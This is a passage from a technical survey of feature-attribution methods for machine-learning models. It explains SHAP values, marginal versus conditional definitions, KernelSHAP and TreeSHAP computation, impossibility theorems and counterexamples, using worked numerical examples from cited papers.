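| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
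| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two SHAP values sum to 0.6, the difference between this applicant's score of 0.8 and the baseline of 0.2. Income alone adds 0.3 and debt alone adds 0.1, so the remaining 0.2 arises only when the model has both. The rule splits that joint effect equally, giving income 0.4 and debt 0.2. A reader who sees only income's 0.4 can't tell how much of it depends on the debt figure. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) therefore also proposed SHAP interaction values, which report the parts separately. In this example, they are 0.3 for income alone, 0.1 for debt alone, and 0.1 to each for the joint effect.

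### The properties that single it out

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties, which Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, state as follows:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features). This is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get the same score.
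- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any set gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of several functions, each feature's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for those functions.

In the proof of uniqueness, v is a weighted sum of simple functions, each equal to 1 when every feature in a particular group is present and 0 otherwise. For each function, features outside the group get zero by the dummy property, and features inside it must share the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. By linearity, a feature's value for v is the weighted sum of its shares. In the loan example, the score above the baseline consists of 0.3 for income, 0.1 for debt and 0.2 for the pair, so income must get 0.3 plus half of 0.2, which is 0.4 again.

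Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from slightly different properties, replacing symmetry and linearity with consistency. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features.

An older way of explaining decision trees lacks this property. It follows the row's path down the tree and credits each split with the change in the average output. Consider a tree that outputs 1 only if two yes/no features are both "yes", with all four combinations equally common. The average output is 0.25 at the top, 0.5 after the first "yes" and 1 after the second, so the first feature gets 0.25 and the second 0.5, although the model treats them identically. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues point out that this method considers only the order of the tree's splits. Averaging over both orders gives each feature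 0.375.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether Shapley's rule agrees with people's intuitions. They told online participants a story about three men who share a prize of one dollar for each question the best scorer among them gets right. The men get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they win $5. Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing, and the participants' answers matched it much more closely than they matched other attribution methods. This supports Shapley's rule as a plausible way to share credit, but it doesn't show that SHAP helps anyone understand an unfamiliar model, because the participants already knew how the prize worked.

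### What it means for a feature to be absent

The Shapley formula takes the values v(S) as given. A bank's model needs an entry in every column, so someone has to decide what to put under "debt" when only income is known. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists many different ways of doing this in the literature and concludes that they make the uniqueness result "meaningless". That word is a little strong, since the uniqueness proof still holds once v is fixed, but the proof gives no reason to prefer one v over another.

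The simplest choice is a single baseline row. Chen, Covert and colleagues use a linear model with a column for gender to show that the resulting scores can be arbitrary. If the column records men as 0, an all-zero baseline gives a man's gender a score of 0. If it records men as 1, an equivalent model with the same baseline gives his gender a score of −10. Using the average row as the baseline removes this discrepancy but compares everyone with a person who is half male and half female.

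Most SHAP programs instead average over many replacement values, usually in one of two ways. Marginal SHAP values keep the known features and copy the absent ones from randomly chosen background rows, whatever the known features are:

v(S) = average of F(x_S, x′_rest) over background rows x′

Conditional SHAP values use only replacements that fit the known features:

v(S) = E[ F(X) | X_S = x_S ]

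The right-hand side is the average prediction for rows that share the known values. If the features are independent of one another, the two definitions agree. Otherwise they can give very different answers, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show with a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ be the results of fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and suppose the two are always identical. The model is F = x₁, so it never reads x₂. For the input (1, 1) the calculation is:

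| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of x₁ | ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 | ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25 |
| SHAP value of x₂ | ½ × (0 + 0) = 0 | ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25 |

The only difference is in the third row. Under the conditional definition, knowing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1 and x₂ receives half the credit. Shapley's dummy property still holds, because it concerns v, and x₂ changes v. It may seem broken because most readers would take the property to concern F, which x₂ does not affect.

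Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations. Because these are hard to compute, they approximated them by treating the features as independent, which gives the marginal definition. The terminology is still unsettled. Olsen and Christensen describe the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, one of the most widely used programs, default to the marginal version. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "SHAP value" alone which of the two columns above applies.

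### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes marginal values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data. Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal values on the grounds that a program's inputs cause its output. To find out what one input does, an experimenter would set it by hand and let the others vary as they normally do. Changing one input to the program has no effect on the others, so there is no reason to adjust them to match.

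Conditional values can mislead people by crediting columns that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten available columns, but conditional values also credited the other seven. They warn that someone auditing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it responds to a feature such as sex. Conditional values also depend on which columns the analyst includes in the explanation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index. When they added that column to the conditional explanation, it received credit and the scores of the columns the model used fell.

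They also compared the two versions on loan data. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, set the top ones to their average one at a time, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. The marginal ranking lowered it much faster. However, this result was close to guaranteed. For a linear model such as theirs, the marginal SHAP value is

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

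where βᵢ is the model's coefficient. This is exactly how much the output changes when feature i moves to its average. The test confirms that marginal values describe the model's arithmetic, but an applicant usually cannot move a feature such as age to the average.

The main objection to marginal values is that they rely on impossible inputs. Copying columns from other rows can produce a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment, and nothing in training determined how the model should score such a person. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, demonstrated the problem with artificial data. In 99% of the rows, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value. In the remaining 1%, the first five features disagreed with the other fifteen. A model learned to pick out these outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation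 of an outlier should have given the first five features the five highest scores. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Mixing rows creates new outliers, so the marginal calculation averaged over outliers when it was meant to explain what made a row an outlier.

Frye and colleagues knew the formula that had generated their data, so they could draw conditional samples from the true distribution. With real tables, analysts have to estimate that distribution, and a poor estimate can undo the advantage. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case in which every value in the row being explained is unique in the training data, so fixing any one feature leaves only that row to sample from. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the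 orders gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as the same model. In the coin example, a second model F = x₂ would give the same answer as F = x₁ on every row that can occur. The conditional values for x₁ and x₂ are 0.25 and 0.25 under both models, but the marginal values are 0.5 and 0 for F = x₁ and 0 and 0.5 for F = x₂. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal result right because the two models read different columns. Frye and colleagues see it as a weakness because a developer could swap one model for the other to hide dependence on a sensitive feature. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to reduce its direct use of sex. The new network made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Averaged over the dataset, the marginal value for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional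 values for the two networks were similar. An auditor could correctly infer from the marginal values that the network no longer responded to the sex column, but not that its predictions had stopped differing between men and women.

Conditional values have a clearer advantage when the purpose is to learn about the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each group of similar ones and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values also gave credit to related genes that the model had ignored. When they instead fitted the model with a method that shares weight among similar genes, marginal values spread the credit too.

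Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, but that most explanations are meant to describe a particular model and should use marginal values. That seems reasonable for a lender or developer who checks for strongly related columns, where the impossible rows are most likely to distort the result. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) attempts a compromise by limiting marginal replacements to a region of plausible inputs. In its simulations, as correlations grew, a feature the model did not use received less spurious credit than under the conditional definition.

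### The cost of an exact calculation

Each feature can be known or unknown, so d features give 2^d possible sets of known features, and the formula uses v(S) for every set. Ten features give 1,024 sets, 20 give about a million and 30 give about a billion. With 20 features and 100 background rows, an exact marginal calculation for one applicant takes roughly 100 million runs of the model. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues note that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast for every kind of model as the number of features grows.

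KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, reduces the number of sets. It is a version of LIME with different weights. The program turns random sets of features on and off, fills in the absent ones from background rows, and fits the additive formula g to the model's outputs. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the fit includes every set and gives each one the weight

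π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three has a weight of 1/4 and a set of two has a weight of 1/8, so the smallest and largest sets count most. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces g to match the model exactly there.

In the loan example, the empty set fixes φ₀ at 0.2, and the full set requires the income and debt scores to sum to 0.6. The set with only income would give income a score of 0.3. The set with only debt would give debt a score of 0.1, which leaves 0.5 for income. These two sets have equal weight, so the best fit for income is halfway between 0.3 and 0.5. That is 0.4, the same SHAP value as before.

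In practice, KernelSHAP fits g to a sample of the sets, which makes it usable on any model, but its scores vary somewhat from run to run. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that KernelSHAP also estimates marginal values, although Lundberg and Lee presented it as an approximation of conditional ones.

TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. It explains tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of trees. Tree ensembles are not deep networks, but they are commonly used for tabular data. In 2019 Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found that tree ensembles predicted better than neural networks on all three of their medical datasets. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, still describe LightGBM, a tree ensemble, as an industry standard. Deep models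 have been catching up, and Olsen and Christensen cite results in which TabPFN, a transformer for tables, outperformed leading tree ensembles on several benchmarks.

Whether a row reaches a given leaf of a tree depends only on the features tested along the way, so TreeSHAP doesn't need to try every combination of features. It moves down each tree once, tracking how many feature sets of each size would lead to each branch, and combines the totals at the leaves. For T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D, the number of steps grows in proportion to T × L × D². With 1,000 trees, 100 leaves and a depth of 10, this is on the order of 10 million steps, regardless of how many features the table has. The results are exact for the chosen definition of v. For a dataset of kidney patients with 333 features, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days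 of processor time for the SHAP values and over three years for the interaction values.

TreeSHAP has two settings for absent features. The interventional setting computes marginal values from background rows. The path-dependent setting needs no background rows. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training rows went each way. The result can differ from the true conditional expectation, although Lundberg, Erion and colleagues presented it as one. A tree for the coin example would split only on x₁. With only x₂ known, the path-dependent setting would weight both branches equally and get 0.5, whereas the true conditional expectation is 1. Frye and colleagues found that on real survey data the path-dependent results roughly tracked marginal values, but gave extra credit to features that the trees split on early.

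DeepSHAP is a faster approximation for neural networks. It extends DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity for the row being explained with its activity for a reference row. Suppose the input to a ReLU unit is −1 for the reference row and 3 for the row being explained. The input rises by 4 and the output by 3, from 0 to 3, so DeepLIFT passes back 3/4 of a unit of credit for each unit of change in the input. A feature responsible for 2 of the 4 units of change gets 1.5 units of credit. DeepLIFT works backwards through the layers in one pass per reference row, and DeepSHAP averages the results over many reference rows. Lundberg and Lee derive DeepSHAP by calculating SHAP values for small components of the network and multiplying them together like slopes. They describe the result as an approximation because the multiplication treats each component as if it were linear.

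GradientSHAP also needs access to the network's slopes. It takes the integrated gradients formula from the previous section, picks both the baseline x′ and the position α along the path at random, and averages over many draws:

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Despite its name, GradientSHAP doesn't always approach the Shapley values as the number of draws increases. In the earlier min(x₁, x₂) example, which has a single baseline, it gives the integrated gradients scores of 1 and 0, not the Shapley values of ½ and ½.

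None of these shortcuts solves the problem of estimating conditional values. One approach fits a statistical model of how the columns vary together and draws the absent features from it. Another trains a separate model for each set S to predict the black box's output from the features in S alone, since the best such prediction is v(S). Eight features form 256 sets, and v is simple to calculate for the empty and full sets, so this approach requires 254 models. Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN, which takes training rows as part of its input and needs no retraining for a new set. It gave the most accurate values in most of their tests, and in the rest it came close to the best method in a fraction of the time. In a simulation with bell-shaped data, methods that assumed this shape did better than TabPFN, but they became notably worse when the data had another shape.

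Businesses that need explanations within milliseconds can also train a second network to output SHAP values directly. Training takes time, but each explanation then requires only one run of that network. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used this method to compare eight definitions of an absent feature.

### From single predictions to a global ranking

To rank features across a whole dataset, analysts usually average the size of each feature's SHAP values and ignore the signs. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, write the importance of feature j over m rows as

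Iⱼ = (1/m) × Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

where φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j in row i. Without the absolute value, a feature that adds 0.4 to half the applicants' scores and takes 0.4 from the rest would have an importance of zero.

Ranking features by their mean absolute SHAP value doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Kim and colleagues prove that a feature can rank first even though a straight line fitted to the model's predictions would give it a slope of zero. This happens, for example, when predicted risk is high for both very low and very high blood pressure. Averaging also hides rare but large effects. A condition that adds 1 to the predicted risk of 1% of patients, and has a SHAP value close to zero for everyone else, gets an importance of about 0.01. A feature that shifts every prediction by 0.02 would rank above it. Analysts can avoid both problems by plotting each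 row as a separate dot, positioned by its SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues used such plots to find uncommon risk factors for death that had a large effect.

The ranking also measures influence on predictions, whether or not the predictions are right. A related method, SAGE, applies Shapley's formula to the model's error instead, so a feature scores highly only if it makes the model more accurate.

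### Causes and advice

Like the asthma explanation in the first section, a SHAP value describes the model, not what a feature does in the world. When Janzing and colleagues call marginal values causal, they mean only that a program's inputs cause its output, and they explicitly set aside any causal relations between the real features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that includes a feature's indirect effects through other features, but an analyst must supply the causal relations because neither the model nor the SHAP calculation can provide them.

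A SHAP value also does not measure the effect of removing a feature. In the loan example, hiding income from the model lowers the expected score from 0.8 to 0.3, a drop of 0.5, but income's SHAP value is 0.4. Retraining the model without the income column could give a third result, because the new model might rely more on debt.

SHAP values can be misleading when used as advice on what to change. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the score of anyone who earns more than €30,000, and income has no other effect. If half of the background rows are above that threshold, an applicant earning €31,000 has a marginal SHAP value of 0.15 for income, but earning more would not raise the score. Applicants earning €29,500 and €10,000 both have a value of −0.15, although the first needs just over €500 more to gain the 0.3 and the second needs just over €20,000 more.

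## What can be proved about attribution scores

The example of the €30,000 income threshold showed that a SHAP value can be correct without showing what a slightly higher income would do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general limit on integrated gradients and marginal SHAP values. Two models can behave in opposite ways near an input and still have exactly the same scores there. Researchers have also proved that the same scores describe some models perfectly, so how much each theorem matters in practice depends on which models and questions it covers.

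### What a score reveals about a small change

A user may want to decide between two statements about how a model behaves near an input x. In algorithmic recourse, which means advice on how to obtain a different decision, the statements might be that a slightly higher income raises the output and that it lowers the output. When the user is checking for a spurious feature, they might be that the output responds to small changes in the feature and that it doesn't. The user sees the attributions and then chooses a statement by any rule, including a randomized one.

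Bilodeau and colleagues judge such a rule in the way a statistician judges a medical test. Its sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when "yes" is correct, and its specificity is the probability of answering "no" when "no" is correct. Both figures are for the model on which the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the attributions and says "yes" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem implies that no rule based on the attributions can beat this kind of guessing:

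specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The bound applies to attribution methods that are complete, with the average prediction over the baseline as the starting point, and linear, so that adding two models adds their scores. For SHAP and integrated gradients, these properties have a simple consequence when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d). The score of feature j is then

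aⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

This formula compares the height of fⱼ at one point with its average height. Knowing how high a village lies above the surrounding country doesn't tell anyone which way the ground slopes in the village, and the proof turns on the same gap. Take a model with one feature, a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the input x = 0:

| Model | Behaviour near x = 0 | Average over the baseline | Attribution at x = 0 |
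|---|---|---|---|
| x | Slope of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 if \|x\| ≤ 0.2, otherwise x moved 0.2 towards zero | Flat | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, \|x\| − 0.2) | Flat | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| x + max(0, \|x\| − 0.2) | Slope of 1 | 0.32 | −0.32 |

A user can't tell from a score of either 0 or −0.32 whether the model is rising or flat. Reading a zero score as "no effect" and a nonzero score as an effect gives the wrong answer for both the first and third models. The first gets 0 although its output changes with every small step, and the third gets −0.32 although no step shorter than 0.2 changes its output.

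The general proof constructs such a pair from any two local behaviours that the user wants to tell apart. It extends each behaviour beyond the neighbourhood of x, then raises or lowers the distant parts until both models have the same attributions. The user must then say "yes" with the same probability p for both models. Since "yes" is correct for one model and "no" for the other, the sensitivity is at most p and the specificity is at most 1 − p, which gives the bound.

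This construction needs two assumptions. Some of the baseline's probability must lie outside the neighbourhood, because otherwise the distant parts would not affect the average. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine each local behaviour with the distant behaviour the proof requires. Piecewise linear functions are enough, and ReLU networks can represent them.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as those from SHAP and integrated gradients do. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata at once, which is a different claim. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional SHAP values to future work.

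Defenders of SHAP can reply that this is a worst case. Sensitivity and specificity are both defined by the least favourable model in a rich class, and training might never produce a model like it.

A rough argument suggests that misleading scores may not be rare. Suppose the score is the sum of two independent parts of similar size, one from the model's slope near x and one from its behaviour further away, and each part is equally likely to be positive or negative. The distant part is larger half of the time, and half of those times it has the opposite sign to the near part, so the score has the wrong sign in a quarter of cases. This figure depends on these assumptions about the models, so it isn't an error rate for the networks that banks or hospitals use.

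The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they measure the slope at x itself. They can still mislead someone asking for recourse, who usually has a larger change in mind. If a model's output rises with income up to €31,000 and then falls equally steeply, the slope at €30,900 is positive, but a €1,000 rise would lower the output. How reliable the slope is depends on the size of the change and how quickly the slope varies around x.

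Direct evaluation avoids this problem by running the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their task concretely, because evaluating the model many times can then outperform many of the more complex attribution methods. A program draws random inputs from the neighbourhood the user cares about, runs the model on each and records the output. If at least 1% of the inputs in that neighbourhood would reverse a decision, the probability that 300 random draws miss all of them is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. This limit holds however complicated the model is.

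Detecting rarer reversals takes more draws, about 3,000 if only 0.1% of the inputs would reverse the decision. That is still far fewer runs of the model than an exact marginal SHAP calculation needs for a table with 20 columns. Someone also has to decide beforehand which changes count, which may be harder. This method therefore cannot replace an attribution for a user who only wants to see what stands out.

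### Decisive features with a score of zero

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors make a different criticism, that SHAP values can rank features in the wrong order. According to *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), earlier reports of problems concerned practical tools, which only approximate Shapley values. The newer counterexamples use exact values, so more accurate software would not correct the rankings.

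*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a model small enough to check by hand. It has two features, each equal to 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ is 0, the output is −0.5 when x₂ is 0 and 1.5 when x₂ is 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which the output is 1.

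| Features known | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| x₁ only | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Learning x₁ before x₂ raises the expected output by 0.25, and learning it after x₂ lowers the expected output by 0.25. The SHAP value of x₁ is the average of these changes, which is 0. For x₂, the changes are 0.5 when it is learned first and 0 when it is learned second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. Yet fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, whatever the value of x₂.

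Létoffé and colleagues call the zero misleading because of how they define relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction when their current values are held fixed. A set is minimal if no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Here the only minimal set is {x₁}, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

Counterexamples exist for other models too. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes/no features from four upwards, there is a function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) similarly proves that irrelevant features can have the largest score and relevant ones a score of zero. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous model with a limit on how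 steeply it can change, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output. These proofs show that such models exist, but not how often training produces one.

SHAP's defenders can argue that the zero is correct, because the SHAP value of x₁ is an average of its effects on the expected output, and here the two effects cancel out. That definition does not imply that a feature with a score of zero is logically unimportant, or that a feature with a positive score is needed to guarantee the output.

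In practice, though, people sort features by SHAP value, read the top of the list as the reasons for a prediction and ignore the bottom. The criticism still applies to that use. An auditor who dropped x₁ from a report because its SHAP value was zero would have removed the one feature that determines the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that the problem Shapley's formula solves does not match what people want to use the answer for, except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

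As a remedy, Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the function v. In their version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0.

The corrected scores have limits too, because they can miss how much more one feature matters than another. In the model 100x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1, only knowing both features guarantees the exact output, so each gets a score of ½ even though x₁ matters a hundred times as much. An analyst can ignore small differences in the output, but must then choose a tolerance. With a tolerance of 1, x₁ gets the full score and x₂ gets zero. For complex models, checking a guarantee over all possible inputs also takes too long, so the program checks it only on a sample.

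The two definitions often disagree on real data. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under each definition for models trained on eleven datasets, measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0 for a convolutional network that recognizes handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two, although the digit results support this much better than the iris results. A low overlap shows only that the choice of definition matters, since both rankings could be correct answers to different questions.

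Some features get a nonzero SHAP value even though they are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus electrical hum and a second sensor records only the hum. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. The second reading has no statistical association with the signal, but if it is 3 units above its average, its marginal SHAP value is −3. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and both marginal and conditional SHAP values among the methods that assign importance to suppressors.

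This is the right result for a developer, because the model would fail without the second sensor, but it's a problem for a scientist who takes the scores as a list of things related to the outcome. Conditional values, which did better at finding the genes behind a simulated drug response, have the same problem. Knowing the hum alone doesn't help predict the signal, but once the first reading is known, learning the hum changes the expected output.

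### Models that SHAP values describe exactly

SHAP values can fully recover a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, such as one for age and one for income. The curves can have any shape, but no feature changes the effect of another. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the height of its curve, measured from the curve's average. This holds even when the features are strongly correlated, but the proof for conditional SHAP values requires independent features.

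They checked the result by training a GAM on travel data from a US population survey and running KernelSHAP on the model. When they plotted one feature's SHAP values for many people, the dots lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature, including its sudden steps.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, even though every model in the table of slopes above is additive, because the two results differ in how many rows the user sees. One SHAP value gives the height of a curve at one point but not its slope, while values from many rows trace the curve. For the model x, the scores at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 are −0.1, 0 and 0.1, whereas for the second model in that table all three scores are 0. Someone who knows that a model is additive can therefore learn its local behaviour from a plot of many SHAP values, but not from a single explanation.

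Interactions spoil this. Bordt and von Luxburg show that any model can be written as a sum of single-feature terms, terms for pairs, terms for triples and so on, and that the SHAP value of feature i divides each joint term equally:

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ × (sum of pair terms with i) + ⅓ × (sum of triple terms with i) + …

The formula explains why the decisive feature x₁ scored zero. At the input (1, 1), the term for x₁ alone is 0.25, the term for x₂ alone is 0.5, and the term for the pair is −0.5. Half of the pair's term goes to x₁ and cancels its 0.25. SHAP interaction values, which report the pair separately, would have shown that x₁ clearly affected the output. An ordinary SHAP value cannot show whether it comes from one simple effect or from many interactions that partly cancel out.

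Reporting every interaction would solve the problem in theory, but ten features form 1,023 possible groups, which is more scores than anyone can read. The scores are also hard to estimate. In tests on a checkerboard pattern, Bordt and von Luxburg could precisely measure an interaction among three features. They could reliably detect one among seven, but measuring it precisely would have taken a prohibitive number of samples. With too few samples, spurious effects appeared for smaller groups of features.

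### The inputs that each method describes

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a more sympathetic account of why methods disagree. They prove that eight of them do the same job, which is to fit a linear formula to the black box over some collection of inputs. The methods differ in which inputs they use and in whether they match the model's outputs or its slopes. The linear model 2a + 3b from the first section, with the input (1, 2) and a baseline of zero, shows the effect:

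| Method | Inputs it covers | Scores for a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Inputs extremely close to x | 2 and 3 |
| SmoothGrad | x with random noise added | 2 and 3 |
| Gradient times input | x scaled down very slightly | 2 and 6 |
| Integrated gradients | x scaled by any factor from 0 to 1 | 2 and 6 |
| LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion | x with some features switched off | 2 and 6 |

The eighth method, a variant of LIME that adds continuous noise, also returns 2 and 3. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit the scheme, so they can't be defended this way.

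Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Any linear explanation that fits a nonlinear model well over one set of inputs fits it badly over some other set. For example, a slope of 0 at x = 2 describes the function min(x, 1) perfectly for every input above 1 but fails for every input below 1. An explanation can therefore be called the best only for a specified set of inputs.

One recommendation is to prefer methods that recover the model's weights when the model is linear. For continuous features, this favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad. In a test with linear regression on the World Health Organization's life expectancy data, these methods returned the model's weights, whereas SHAP, LIME, occlusion and integrated gradients returned the weights multiplied by the input. The recommendation assumes that the user wants the weights. If the user wants to know how much a feature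 added to the prediction, the weight multiplied by the input is a good answer.

Methods that switch features off can miss how the model behaves between "on" and "off", which is a stronger reason for caution about them. For example, the one-feature model sin(πx) outputs 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0. With a baseline of 0, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP would all give the feature a score of 0 at x = 1, although the slope at x = 1 is about −3.1.

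Bordt and von Luxburg reject the description of SHAP as local approximation because SHAP values depend on the coordinates of the input but not on how the model behaves in its neighbourhood, and are unrelated to the gradient. Both sides are right about the mathematics. KernelSHAP does fit a linear formula, but it fits it to mixtures of the explained row and background rows, which can lie far from the explained row. Calling these mixtures a neighbourhood is a loose use of the word, and a reader who took it literally would expect the information about small changes that the impossibility theorem rules out.

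The choice of inputs also affects how researchers grade explanations. Using a neural network trained on the life expectancy data, Han and colleagues changed the features that each explanation ranked as least important and measured how much the output moved. SHAP, LIME, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input scored best when those features were set to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad scored best when small random noise was added instead. Such a test partly measures whether the tester and the method changed the inputs in the same way.

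### How much a reader must already know about the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, bring together the negative and positive results for tabular data. They start with all the models that a reader considers possible. The prediction for one row rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, for some samples of other rows, the remaining models can produce fewer combinations of predictions than before. An explanation can meet this definition without identifying the model.

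By this standard, marginal SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Someone could isolate any handful of other applicants in tiny leaves, give them any decisions, and adjust the rest of the tree to keep the averages behind the SHAP values the same. Gradients are likewise uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. These results extend to any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't solve the problem.

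The same scores become informative once the reader knows that the model is simple. Suppose a credit model is a tree with a single split that outputs 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". An approved applicant's income is at the 80th percentile of the background rows, and the SHAP value for income is 0.7. The average output must then be 0.3, so the tree approves 30% of the background rows. Since these include the 80th percentile, the tree must approve everyone above the 70th percentile and refuse everyone else, so one SHAP value is enough to work out the whole model. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values remain informative for trees of small depth, though usually less so than in this example.

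For gradients, it helps to know a limit on how steep the model is and how fast its slope can change. If the output is 1, the slope is −2 and the slope changes by at most 1 per unit, then raising the feature by 0.2 must bring the output to between 0.58 and 0.62. Without such a limit, the output after that increase could be anything.

Ruling models out is a strict standard, because an explanation could make some behaviour much less likely without making it impossible, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. A developer looking for bugs can act on a likely lead and check it afterwards, and Günther and colleagues accept that their negative results may matter little for debugging and data exploration. A rejected applicant or a safety inspector usually has no way to check. For these people, Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing the explanation with facts about the model's stability.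 For example, a lender could state that changing the applicant's income by less than €500 never moves the score by more than 0.05, if it had verified this for the model in use.

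## Tests of whether saliency maps reflect the model

The impossibility theorems show that attributions can mislead, but not how often the saliency maps of trained networks do. This is hard to find out because there is usually nothing to check a map against. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who already knew which pixels mattered to a network would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly. They scramble the network and see whether the map changes, remove the highlighted pixels and see whether the prediction changes, or build images where they know what the network must use.

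### Scrambling the network

A faithful map should change once the network has lost what it learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photos, with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output back towards the input. After each stage they made new maps of the same images and compared them with the originals. Randomizing one layer at a time while leaving the others intact gave similar results.

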